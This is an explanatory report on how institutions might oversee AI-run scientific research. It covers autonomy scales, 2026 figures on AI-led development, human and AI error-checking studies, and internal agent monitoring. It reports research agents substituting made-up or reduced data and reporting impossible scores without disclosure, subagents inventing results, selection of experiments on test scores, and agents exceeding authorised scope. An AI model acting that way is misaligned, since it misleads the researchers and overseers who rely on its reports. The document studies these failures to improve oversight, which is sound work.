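# Professional roles for overseeing AI-run research in science institutions

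## What is AI-run research, and who answers for it today?

In AI-run research, an AI system rather than a person chooses and carries out most of the steps between the question and the result. A scientist may still pose the question and be named as an author of the paper, but software reads the literature, chooses a hypothesis, writes the analysis code or sends commands to a laboratory robot, and interprets the results. In most recent cases the software is an AI research agent, a system built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans and carries out multi-step research tasks using tools such as code, databases or instruments.

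Universities, institutes and companies already have rules about who answers for research, but these mostly assume that a person made each important choice and can explain it afterwards. AI-run research weakens that assumption, so institutions have to decide who checks the work, steps in when needed and answers for that oversight. That person is the overseer, whatever their job title. Few institutions have created a post for an overseer.

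### Kinds of system

The field is older than language models, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts its machines into four overlapping classes. (Ross King's own group built one of the earliest, so his account of who came first is partly a claim about his own work.)

An AI scientific assistant supports one or more research activities under close human direction, such as by searching the literature on request. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out a whole computational workflow, and need not act on the physical world. King's example is The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished machine-learning manuscript, then simulates a peer review of it.

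In a self-driving laboratory, software uses the results of each physical experiment to choose the next, within a domain that people have set beforehand. Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery, screened compounds in this way. King reserves the last class, the AI Scientist, for systems that also form explanations. These systems generate hypotheses, choose and run experiments to distinguish between them, and revise their conclusions. Adam, which studied yeast genetics, represented competing hypotheses in logical form and updated the probability of each as the robot's results came in.

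Despite its name, the program called The AI Scientist belongs to King's agentic class rather than his AI Scientist class, because it works only in software and mostly makes small changes to existing machine-learning code. King also argues that no current system matches the breadth of a first-rate human scientist, since people still choose the domain, the instruments and the permitted actions.

The classes are useful for oversight because they show where a person is last involved in the work. With an assistant, someone takes each result and decides what to do with it, but in the other three classes the AI can make many choices before anyone looks.

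*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a finer scale, called BASE, for large shared facilities where visiting scientists get 48 to 96 hours with an X-ray or neutron beam. The scale is modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. It is only one author's proposal, but it is useful here because it distinguishes who operates the equipment from who interprets the data.

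| BASE level | Who operates | Who or what interprets | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | Person | Person | Everything |
| 1 Scripted | System | A fixed script | Writing the script, which runs on even if the sample fails |
| 2 Reflexive | System | Feedback on single values, such as beam intensity | Choosing the procedure that the system then tunes |
| 3 Heuristic | System | Software that compares the data with a physical model | Naming the features to look for and the limits; taking over outside them |
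| 4 Supervisory | System | An agent that plans across many samples | A veto over significant changes, and the liability |
| 5 Autonomous | System | The system | No part in the experiment itself |

The step to Level 3 is the technically difficult one, because raw X-ray data are often unintelligible until a computer has reconstructed an image from them, and the system has to do this fast enough to act on the result. Le Houx writes the condition as τ_loop ≤ t_dynamics / κ, where τ_loop is the total delay of the loop (reading the detector, moving the data, reconstructing and interpreting them, moving the equipment), t_dynamics is the time in which the thing under study changes, and κ is a safety factor of at least 10. For example, a crack that advances one micrometre per second, observed at a resolution of 100 nanometres, crosses one resolution step in 100 milliseconds, so the whole loop has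 to finish within 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte frame over a standard network link takes about 80 milliseconds, so such systems often have to work from reduced data.

No person can approve decisions that must be made every ten milliseconds. People control an experiment like this by setting limits before it begins, taking over when the system leaves those limits, and reviewing the experiment after it ends.

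The scales define their levels differently, which matters to anyone using them to write a job description. Le Houx treats "self-driving laboratory" as a synonym for Level 5 and gives as his example A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials. King also classes A-Lab as a self-driving laboratory, but his six-level scale puts a system that picks experiments within a predefined question at Level 3, two levels below the top. An institution that promises "human oversight at Level 4 and above" has therefore promised very little unless it specifies which scale it is using.

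### What the systems did in 2026

The most detailed figures on AI-run research come from companies that build AI and use it to develop more AI. The companies made these measurements themselves.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An AI classifier scored the tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI calls its measurement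 efforts preliminary.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

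Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Because Claude models did much of the work of measuring Claude's own role, the exact figure deserves little weight, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as rating noise.

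According to the same disclosure, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action before execution, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 a week went to a human. The monitors were built to find dangerous behaviour, not bad statistics, so the figure does not measure scientific checking. But it suggests how small a part of the activity a person may see.

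An outside assessment followed on 5 November, after METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the gain came from their use of models as research assistants. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

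That sounds more modest than "leads 26%", but both can be true, because a model can finish a good share of the tasks from a short prompt while people still make the most important contributions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reads METR's conclusion in much that way in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published text, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details would help others go faster.

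AI development is also a favourable case for AI-run research, because much of it happens in code and an agent can try again within minutes or hours. Noble (2026), a specialist in medical image analysis, expects in the essay *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that most AI tools in science will remain assistive and specific to one domain for the foreseeable future. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not contradict her forecast, because neither company measured work in biology or chemistry.

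### The validation bottleneck

In those other sciences, the more immediate change is in how researchers spend their time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July policy essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas abundant and fairly cheap, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It calls this a validation bottleneck.

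One of its cases concerns José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent nearly ten years establishing how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, with the answer still unpublished, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, with his team's at the top of the list. The essay counts this as years saved, but Penadés recognised the right answer because he had already done the experiments. A laboratory that had not done them would still have needed experiments to find out which explanation was right.

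In another case, laboratory tests showed what nobody could have told from the arguments for each drug. Gary Peltz at Stanford wanted existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring.

Mathematics is the partial exception, because a computer can verify a proof once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. Even there, Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. Elsewhere, automated laboratories may ease the bottleneck somewhat, but they suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

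Google DeepMind sells AI tools for generating research ideas and asks governments to pay for more of the testing, so its framing suits its interests. Its underlying claim still seems right. If proposals multiply and the capacity to test them does not, choosing what to test and checking the results become a larger share of the work.

In the essay, "validation" mostly means finding out whether an idea is true. An overseer also has to find out whether the agent did what its report describes. Confirming the idea doesn't settle this, because a hypothesis can be correct even when the analysis behind it was worthless. Google DeepMind researcher Vivek Natarajan touches on this second task when warning that a single invented claim on page 10 of an output can invalidate the whole, and the essay adds that catching such errors can take a scientist with deep expertise. This work is expensive, and institutions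 have not usually assigned it to anyone in particular.

### Who answers now

Three existing arrangements cover parts of the job, with legal duties that vary by country and funder.

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a funded project. The PI chooses the questions, supervises the people who do the work, and is responsible to the institution and the funder for how the project runs and what it reports.

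A research integrity officer (RIO) administers an institution's handling of misconduct allegations. When a complaint arrives, the RIO makes sure that the institution secures the records and that suitable people examine the case. The work starts with an allegation, and the RIO does not normally search a laboratory's data for mistakes.

Ethics and safety committees review research plans, usually before the work begins. An ethics committee may check whether a study treats its human participants properly, and a safety committee may check whether a laboratory can handle a pathogen safely. Either can withhold approval. They consider the harm a protocol might do much more than whether the eventual analysis is sound.

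Suppose a laboratory asks an agent whether a new coating slows corrosion, and gives it readings from sixty metal plates. The agent writes a routine to clean the data. The routine deletes readings that lie far from the trend, including those from five plates on which the coating failed early. The agent then reports a clear benefit. The PI reads the report and finds it plausible. The doctoral student who started the run only typed in the question, and the company that sold the software has never heard of the coating. If a colleague had deleted the five plates by hand, the RIO would know whom to interview, but in this case no person decided to drop them.

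This is a responsibility gap, a situation in which harm or error occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The PI is formally responsible because of the post they hold, and most institutions would presumably say so. But blaming the PI is fair only if they could have known about the deletion and had a realistic chance to look. If the agent kept a readable log and the PI ignored it, the PI was negligent and there is no gap. If the deletion sat among several thousand steps that nobody had the time or the duty to read, blaming the PI does not identify anyone who could have prevented the error. Whether a gap opens therefore depends a good deal on how the institution has arranged the checking.

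Noble reports five general principles that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed for generative AI in research: disclosure and attribution, verification of AI-generated content and analyses, documentation of AI-generated data, ethics and equity, and continuous monitoring with public engagement. Verification would have caught the missing plates, but the list does not assign that task to any post.

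Le Houx describes the same problem with equipment. At his Level 4, a person keeps a veto and the formal liability that comes with it. But the agent behaves probabilistically, and he argues that if it drives a motor past its safe limit or wrecks a unique sample holder, liability extends beyond the operator to the validation framework that certified the agent's logic. He concludes that every autonomous system needs a safety case, a documented argument that it is acceptably safe, before a facility puts it on the beamline.

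## What goes wrong in AI-run research that an overseer would need to catch?

A job description for someone who oversees an AI research system has to list the ways the system can fail, just as a safety case does. The corrosion example above is imaginary, but researchers have documented a fair number of real failures. Anyone with the right training can see some of them in the published results. Others appear only in the code and logs, or are worth catching only while the agent is still working, so an overseer who reads only finished papers would miss many failures.

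### A-Lab and the 41 new compounds

The most closely examined case is A-Lab, the automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that King and Le Houx place at different levels of autonomy. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

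The targets were materials that physics calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robot arms mixed and heated the powders, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Other models worked out which compounds the product contained and in what proportions. If the target made up half the product or less, an algorithm proposed another recipe. Only 37% of the 355 recipes produced their target, but 41 of the 58 targets (71%) eventually succeeded. The group made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, which raised the rate to 74%. It calculated a rate of 78% (43 of 55) after excluding targets whose predicted stability looked wrong.

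The problem was how A-Lab identified its products. The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it compared the products' patterns with ones simulated from the predicted structures. It then confirmed each match by automated Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure should give and adjusts the structure's details until that pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit shows that the proposed structure could explain the data, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

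Less than six weeks after the paper appeared, chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London posted a preprint disputing it. In the published version, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, discussed all 43 products and concluded that none was new. A-Lab's own classification made seven of the 43 only partial successes, with less than half of the target by weight. Among the other 36, the chemists found at least one of four errors in 35:

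- In 18 cases the fit was so poor that it meant nothing, often because it missed strong peaks.
- In 8 cases the structure file behind the fit differed from the structure that the paper claimed.
- In 24 cases the data gave no evidence that the metal atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version of the compound was already known.
- In 3 cases the identification was right, but other chemists had already reported the compound.

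In an ordered crystal, each metal occupies its own set of positions, while in a disordered one, two or more metals share the same positions at random. The Materials Project, the database that supplied A-Lab's targets, contains no disordered compounds. A predicted ordered structure could therefore look new even when chemists had known its disordered version for decades.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, shows how the chemists reasoned. The predicted ordered structure should produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the width *a* of the mixture's repeating unit follows Vegard's law: *a* = (1 − *x*) × 4.214 + *x* × 4.1718 ångströms, where *x* is the nickel share of the metal atoms. The product measured 4.20311 ångströms, so *x* is about 0.26, very near the one in four in the recipe.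 The simplest reading is that A-Lab had made an ordinary mixed oxide.

Other cases were cruder. The fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained, and the chemists could account for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting materials that had not fully reacted. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the ordered and disordered versions, one of which was already known, give almost identical patterns, so this sort of X-ray diffraction could not show which one A-Lab had made.

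Leeman and colleagues trace much of this to testing only for confirmation. Before announcing a new material, a chemist should ask whether known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the data equally well. An overseer could have asked that at several points. A literature search for disordered relatives of the targets would have raised doubts before the robots mixed any powder. The plots showed the unexplained peaks, and comparing the structure files with the predictions would have exposed the substitutions. None of these checks required access to A-Lab's software. The critics worked from the published supplement, and they do not call their own fits definitive because they had to reconstruct the measurements from images of graphs.

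In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty in their article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. That explanation fits only part of the original text, which defined the targets as new to the lab but also stated that, to the best of the authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports.

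The authors also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had included in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. Reviewers assessed this work too. (The critics' 36 is a different set, since it leaves out partial successes and includes the two compounds made with human help.)

The critics were right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about identification, and how much they disagree depends on what counts as correct. A product with the right elements in the right proportions, but with its metals mixed at random, might count as a success for the platform without being the material that the calculations predicted. The Berkeley group had the original measurements, but even excellent X-ray data cannot distinguish the ordered and randomly mixed versions of a material when they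 give nearly the same pattern.

### Choices that the paper leaves out

In computational research, the finished paper may contain no sign of the error. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript. The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the program that King describes. They looked for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks (the standard datasets for comparing methods), test data leaking into training, misused performance measures, and results selected after the outcomes were known.

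Any existing problem might have appeared in the systems' training data, so the researchers invented a new one. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule might depend, for instance, on whether the fourth symbol is red and the number of squares is even. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

For the benchmark test, the researchers made 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty, gave them random names, shuffled their order and told each system to pick four. In 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest tier, up from 18.0%.

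To test for leakage, the researchers randomly flipped either 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, the data held back to measure how a method performs on cases it has not seen. They did not tell the systems. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, respectively, and no sound method could do much better.

There was no sign that either system had trained on the test set. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth, although the ceiling was 80% or 70%. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. One of those runs reported 66%, below its ceiling of 70%, so a check for impossible scores would not have caught it.

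The researchers found that the systems chose performance measures arbitrarily, but found no evidence that they deliberately chose measures to make their results look better. The researchers defined two equally valid measures, one of them based on shape, and arranged the label errors so that one measure would give better results than the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not it gave the better result. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted other measures, such as its own training loss.

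The fourth test, which produced the most serious result, checked whether the systems used test scores to choose between experiments. An agent can try many versions of an experiment in a day, and if it then picks the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. The researchers took sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and had each system's scoring function choose one. They then reversed the test scores but left alone the training scores and the validation scores, which come from held-back examples that may properly be used to choose between versions. The reversal should not have changed the choices. The AI Scientist v2 picked the original top experiment in 82.0% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it, while its picks of the bottom one rose from 0% to 49.0%. Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top experiment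 and from 1% to 10% for the bottom one.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They had the model judge each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
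|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The checker was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers had planted some of the faults, particularly the leaks. These figures are therefore of little use for estimating how often human reviewers would miss such errors, which the next section covers. They do show that evidence of the faults was mostly absent from the paper and at least partly present in the records.

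Even with the records, the checker caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, it would correctly flag about eight of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27. Someone would still have to go through all 35, so a tool like this can help overseers decide what to read but can't replace their reading. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript. That seems right, but it helps only when the logs are complete, and the researchers accept that their method cannot find a fault that leaves no trace in them.

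### Working code, poor judgement

An agent can also keep honest records, run everything correctly and still produce research of little value. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agent had six days for each one, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and open access to the web. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

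The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug by hand. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when the data a certain kind of model receives has drifted from the data it was built on. The agent thought of six approaches, discarded them all within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The other question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and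 the writing so hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and close to their own first attempts. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones too soon and never started again. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

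Outright fabrication was a smaller problem. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments in the final papers. But in five instances a subagent, a helper given work by the main agent, had invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to double-check that work and caught all five. Someone reading only the finished papers could not have known about them. An institution that runs agents without such a check should probably expect some invented results to reach the manuscript.

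The evidence is thin in some respects. It covers two papers, and the reviewers had answered the same question themselves and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some members of the core team are publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress, which they disclose as a possible bias, but reviewer bias would not explain an oversized manuscript or a two-day search abandoned after five hours. Stronger models may do better, although a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

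Timing matters most for an overseer. A referee could have rejected either paper at the end, as the authors did, but by then the agent had used up the time. Someone who checked the research log on the first or second day would have seen a narrow set of tests, a hasty conclusion and most of the budget still available. That person would also need the authority to send the agent back to do more work.

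### Misjudged hazards

In a laboratory with chemicals and glassware, checking an AI's actions afterwards may be too late. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models recognise danger before they act. They photographed 164 laboratory tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. They based the safety criteria on US workplace rules and the international system of chemical hazard labels. They sorted the tasks into four levels of risk. A model should stop and alert someone at the second-highest level, and refuse the task at the highest.

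Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then more open ones, which required it to identify the hazards in a scene, explain the risk and write a safe plan. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 78.5% and trained people scored 92.0%. The gap was wider on the open questions, where the best of the 25 models in the main results reached a safety score of 53.7 out of 100, against 87.3 for people. At the two higher risk levels, the best model judged the danger correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for people.

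Good multiple-choice results were a poor guide to other results. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. Attention maps suggested that the models made errors partly because they focused on solid, high-contrast objects and tended to overlook transparent glassware. Close-up views from the robot's wrists helped more with fine hazards than distant views did.

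Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well have narrowed the gap. The benchmark also tests answers about images, and no robot carried out the plans. Its finding about evaluation is likely to hold for longer. An AI judge gave GPT-4o's plans an average score of 78.4 for workability under safety constraints, but only 32.9% of them matched what human experts had specified. Human participants' plans averaged 88.4, and 85.4% matched. A facility that relies on one AI system to approve another's plans could therefore greatly overestimate their safety. An overseer would have to check the plan before the robot moves and see the bench well enough to make out a transparent beaker.

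### Where each failure is visible

AI agents have also gone beyond what people authorised them to do. A finished paper may not show this, so an overseer needs an independent record of what the agent did.

The table lists what an overseer would need for each of these failures. It includes data leakage because this is a familiar fault in machine learning, although Luo and colleagues did not find it in the two systems they tested.

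| Failure type | Where it is visible | What a checker must have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Known material reported as new (A-Lab) | Target list, before synthesis; final claims | Databases and older literature that include disordered compounds |
| Misidentified product (A-Lab) | Unexplained peaks in the fit; mismatched structure files | Raw measurements, structure files and, where X-rays cannot decide, a second method of analysis |
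| Easy or arbitrary benchmarks | Research plan | The full list of options and the instructions given to the agent |
| Substituted or reduced data | Code and logs; occasionally an impossible score | The original dataset, the code and the logs |
| Data leakage | Code that divides the data | The code and a record of when the agent used each part of the data |
| Arbitrary performance measures | Differences between the instructions and the paper | The original instructions and all computed results |
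| Selection after the fact | History of runs | Every run, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing between them |
| Invented or misreported results | Differences between a reported figure and the raw output | Raw outputs from every subagent and the means to rerun the analysis |
| Ideas abandoned too early, weak tests | Research log, in the first hours or days | The plan, the live log, the remaining budget and authority to redirect the work |
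| Misjudged physical hazard | Proposed plan, before the robot acts | The plan, close-up camera views, hazard labels and authority to stop the work |
| Action outside authorised scope | Record of actions | The agent's permissions and a log that the agent cannot alter |

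## How reliably can people oversee AI systems doing research?

An overseer who has the raw data, the code and a complete log can still miss an error. People supervised automatic machinery long before research agents existed, and psychologists who studied them found that automation makes parts of their job harder. Newer experiments measure how many errors people find in papers, code and analyses that AI systems produced. Most of these experiments are small, and participants usually missed many of the errors.

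### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation makes human oversight harder. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies it to automated laboratories. Bainbridge observes that engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Failures are rare, so the operator gets little practice at handling them, and the ones that do happen are often difficult and costly. The operator therefore meets the hardest cases with less recent experience than someone who still did the whole job by hand. Although the system was built to need people less, it depends heavily on these few interventions.

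Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, extended this to AI in 2023. The more capable and adaptive an AI system is, the harder people find it to understand its behaviour, limits and biases. As they come to rely on it, they also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what the system is doing and is likely to do next, yet they are still expected to notice when it goes wrong. A better system therefore doesn't necessarily make its supervisor's job easier, because the remaining errors are rarer and the supervisor understands less about their causes.

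Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links it to decision fatigue, in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It calls the overall condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). An overseer who reads the agent's summary first, as most people naturally would, therefore judges the work less independently.

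Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists. A chemist with years at the bench knows how a pipette feels when something is off, and can draw on that knowledge when a robot's result looks odd. Someone who trains in a self-driving laboratory may never learn this. Their opinion article does not measure any loss of skill, but if they are right, today's experiments could overestimate how well future overseers will perform, since most of the people in them learned to do the work by hand.

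### How many errors people find

Reviewers miss most errors even in human-written papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and that training helped little.

The closest equivalent for AI-run research comes from Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*. In one run, their research agent built a model that predicts how mutations change a protein's function. They generated a paper from an earlier stage of that run, inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs, and gave eight people one hour to find them. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an "audit agent", an AI assistant that can search those records, trace a claim to its source and rerun an analysis.

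| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Four people with the paper and the code, working for an hour each, found one inserted error between them. The paper's headline claim that audit agents help people find 14 times as many errors rests on that single find, and one more would have halved the ratio. The makers of the tool also ran the test. Still, the gap is large, and it points the same way as the test by Luo and colleagues, in which an AI checker did little better than guessing until it saw the logs and code. (The reports that matched nothing may include real faults in the agent's work as well as false alarms.)

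The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session it wrongly flagged a numerical error and retracted it only after the participant pointed to evidence in a figure. A less confident reviewer would probably have reported the false error.

Queen and colleagues also ran a version without people. They altered 25 of 50 claims from a finished project to inflate the results, then had an AI auditor try to identify them. They scored it by F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that had in fact been altered. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. It did worse with the records of two other systems, where the correct figure was sometimes hard to find in notebook output. In one of those, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose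 a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the logs, but scattered across separate experiments. An institution that requires agents to keep logs should therefore also check whether anyone can find things in them.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) analysed three sessions at a synchrotron in New York in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours in total. A lead agent delegated to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots. All messages were saved, and an AI model identified who introduced, who caught and who fixed each corrected error. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialists' errors in the three sessions. The lead agent caught 41–48% of all errors, many of them its own.

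These percentages don't measure how reliably errors were detected, because an agent may have corrected an error before the scientist could see it, and errors that nobody noticed are missing from the data. The errors the scientist caught are more informative. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and corrected the faulty code. In another, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. The agents were good at diagnosing problems from code and logs, while the scientist was more likely to notice that the output made no physical sense. The agents also caught the scientist naming the wrong data folder and giving a value that was off by a factor of ten.

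This evidence comes from one scientist on one beamline, and the labels depend on judgement. Human annotators checked samples of the model's reconstructions and confirmed 62–86% of them.

Human review can also catch what automated checks miss. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote software to model tritium trapped in damaged materials. The agent left out the term for tritium released as the damage heals because the paper it was working from had omitted it. The software ran, but overestimated the trapped tritium. Extensive testing and a reviewer deliberately looking for faults revealed the omission, which automated checks alone had not. Similarly, *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that in a large 2025 replication exercise in social science, AI-led teams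 were substantially worse than other teams at identifying coding and data errors.

Oversight doesn't help if the reviewer cannot follow the work. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports a study in which marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI-produced analyses of marketing data, with explanations in ordinary language. The researchers repeatedly warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes and explicitly asked them to look for some. They concluded that such users cannot reliably verify these analyses on their own. Laying out the steps and alternatives more clearly helped, but many participants still struggled. A principal investigator who doesn't read code may have similar difficulty.

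### Reviewing with AI

Since people miss so much, an obvious response is to have other AI systems check the work first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. That looks much better than the quarter to a third that human reviewers caught, although the papers and errors were different. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of changing it. The five corroded plates in the earlier example would be an error of that type.

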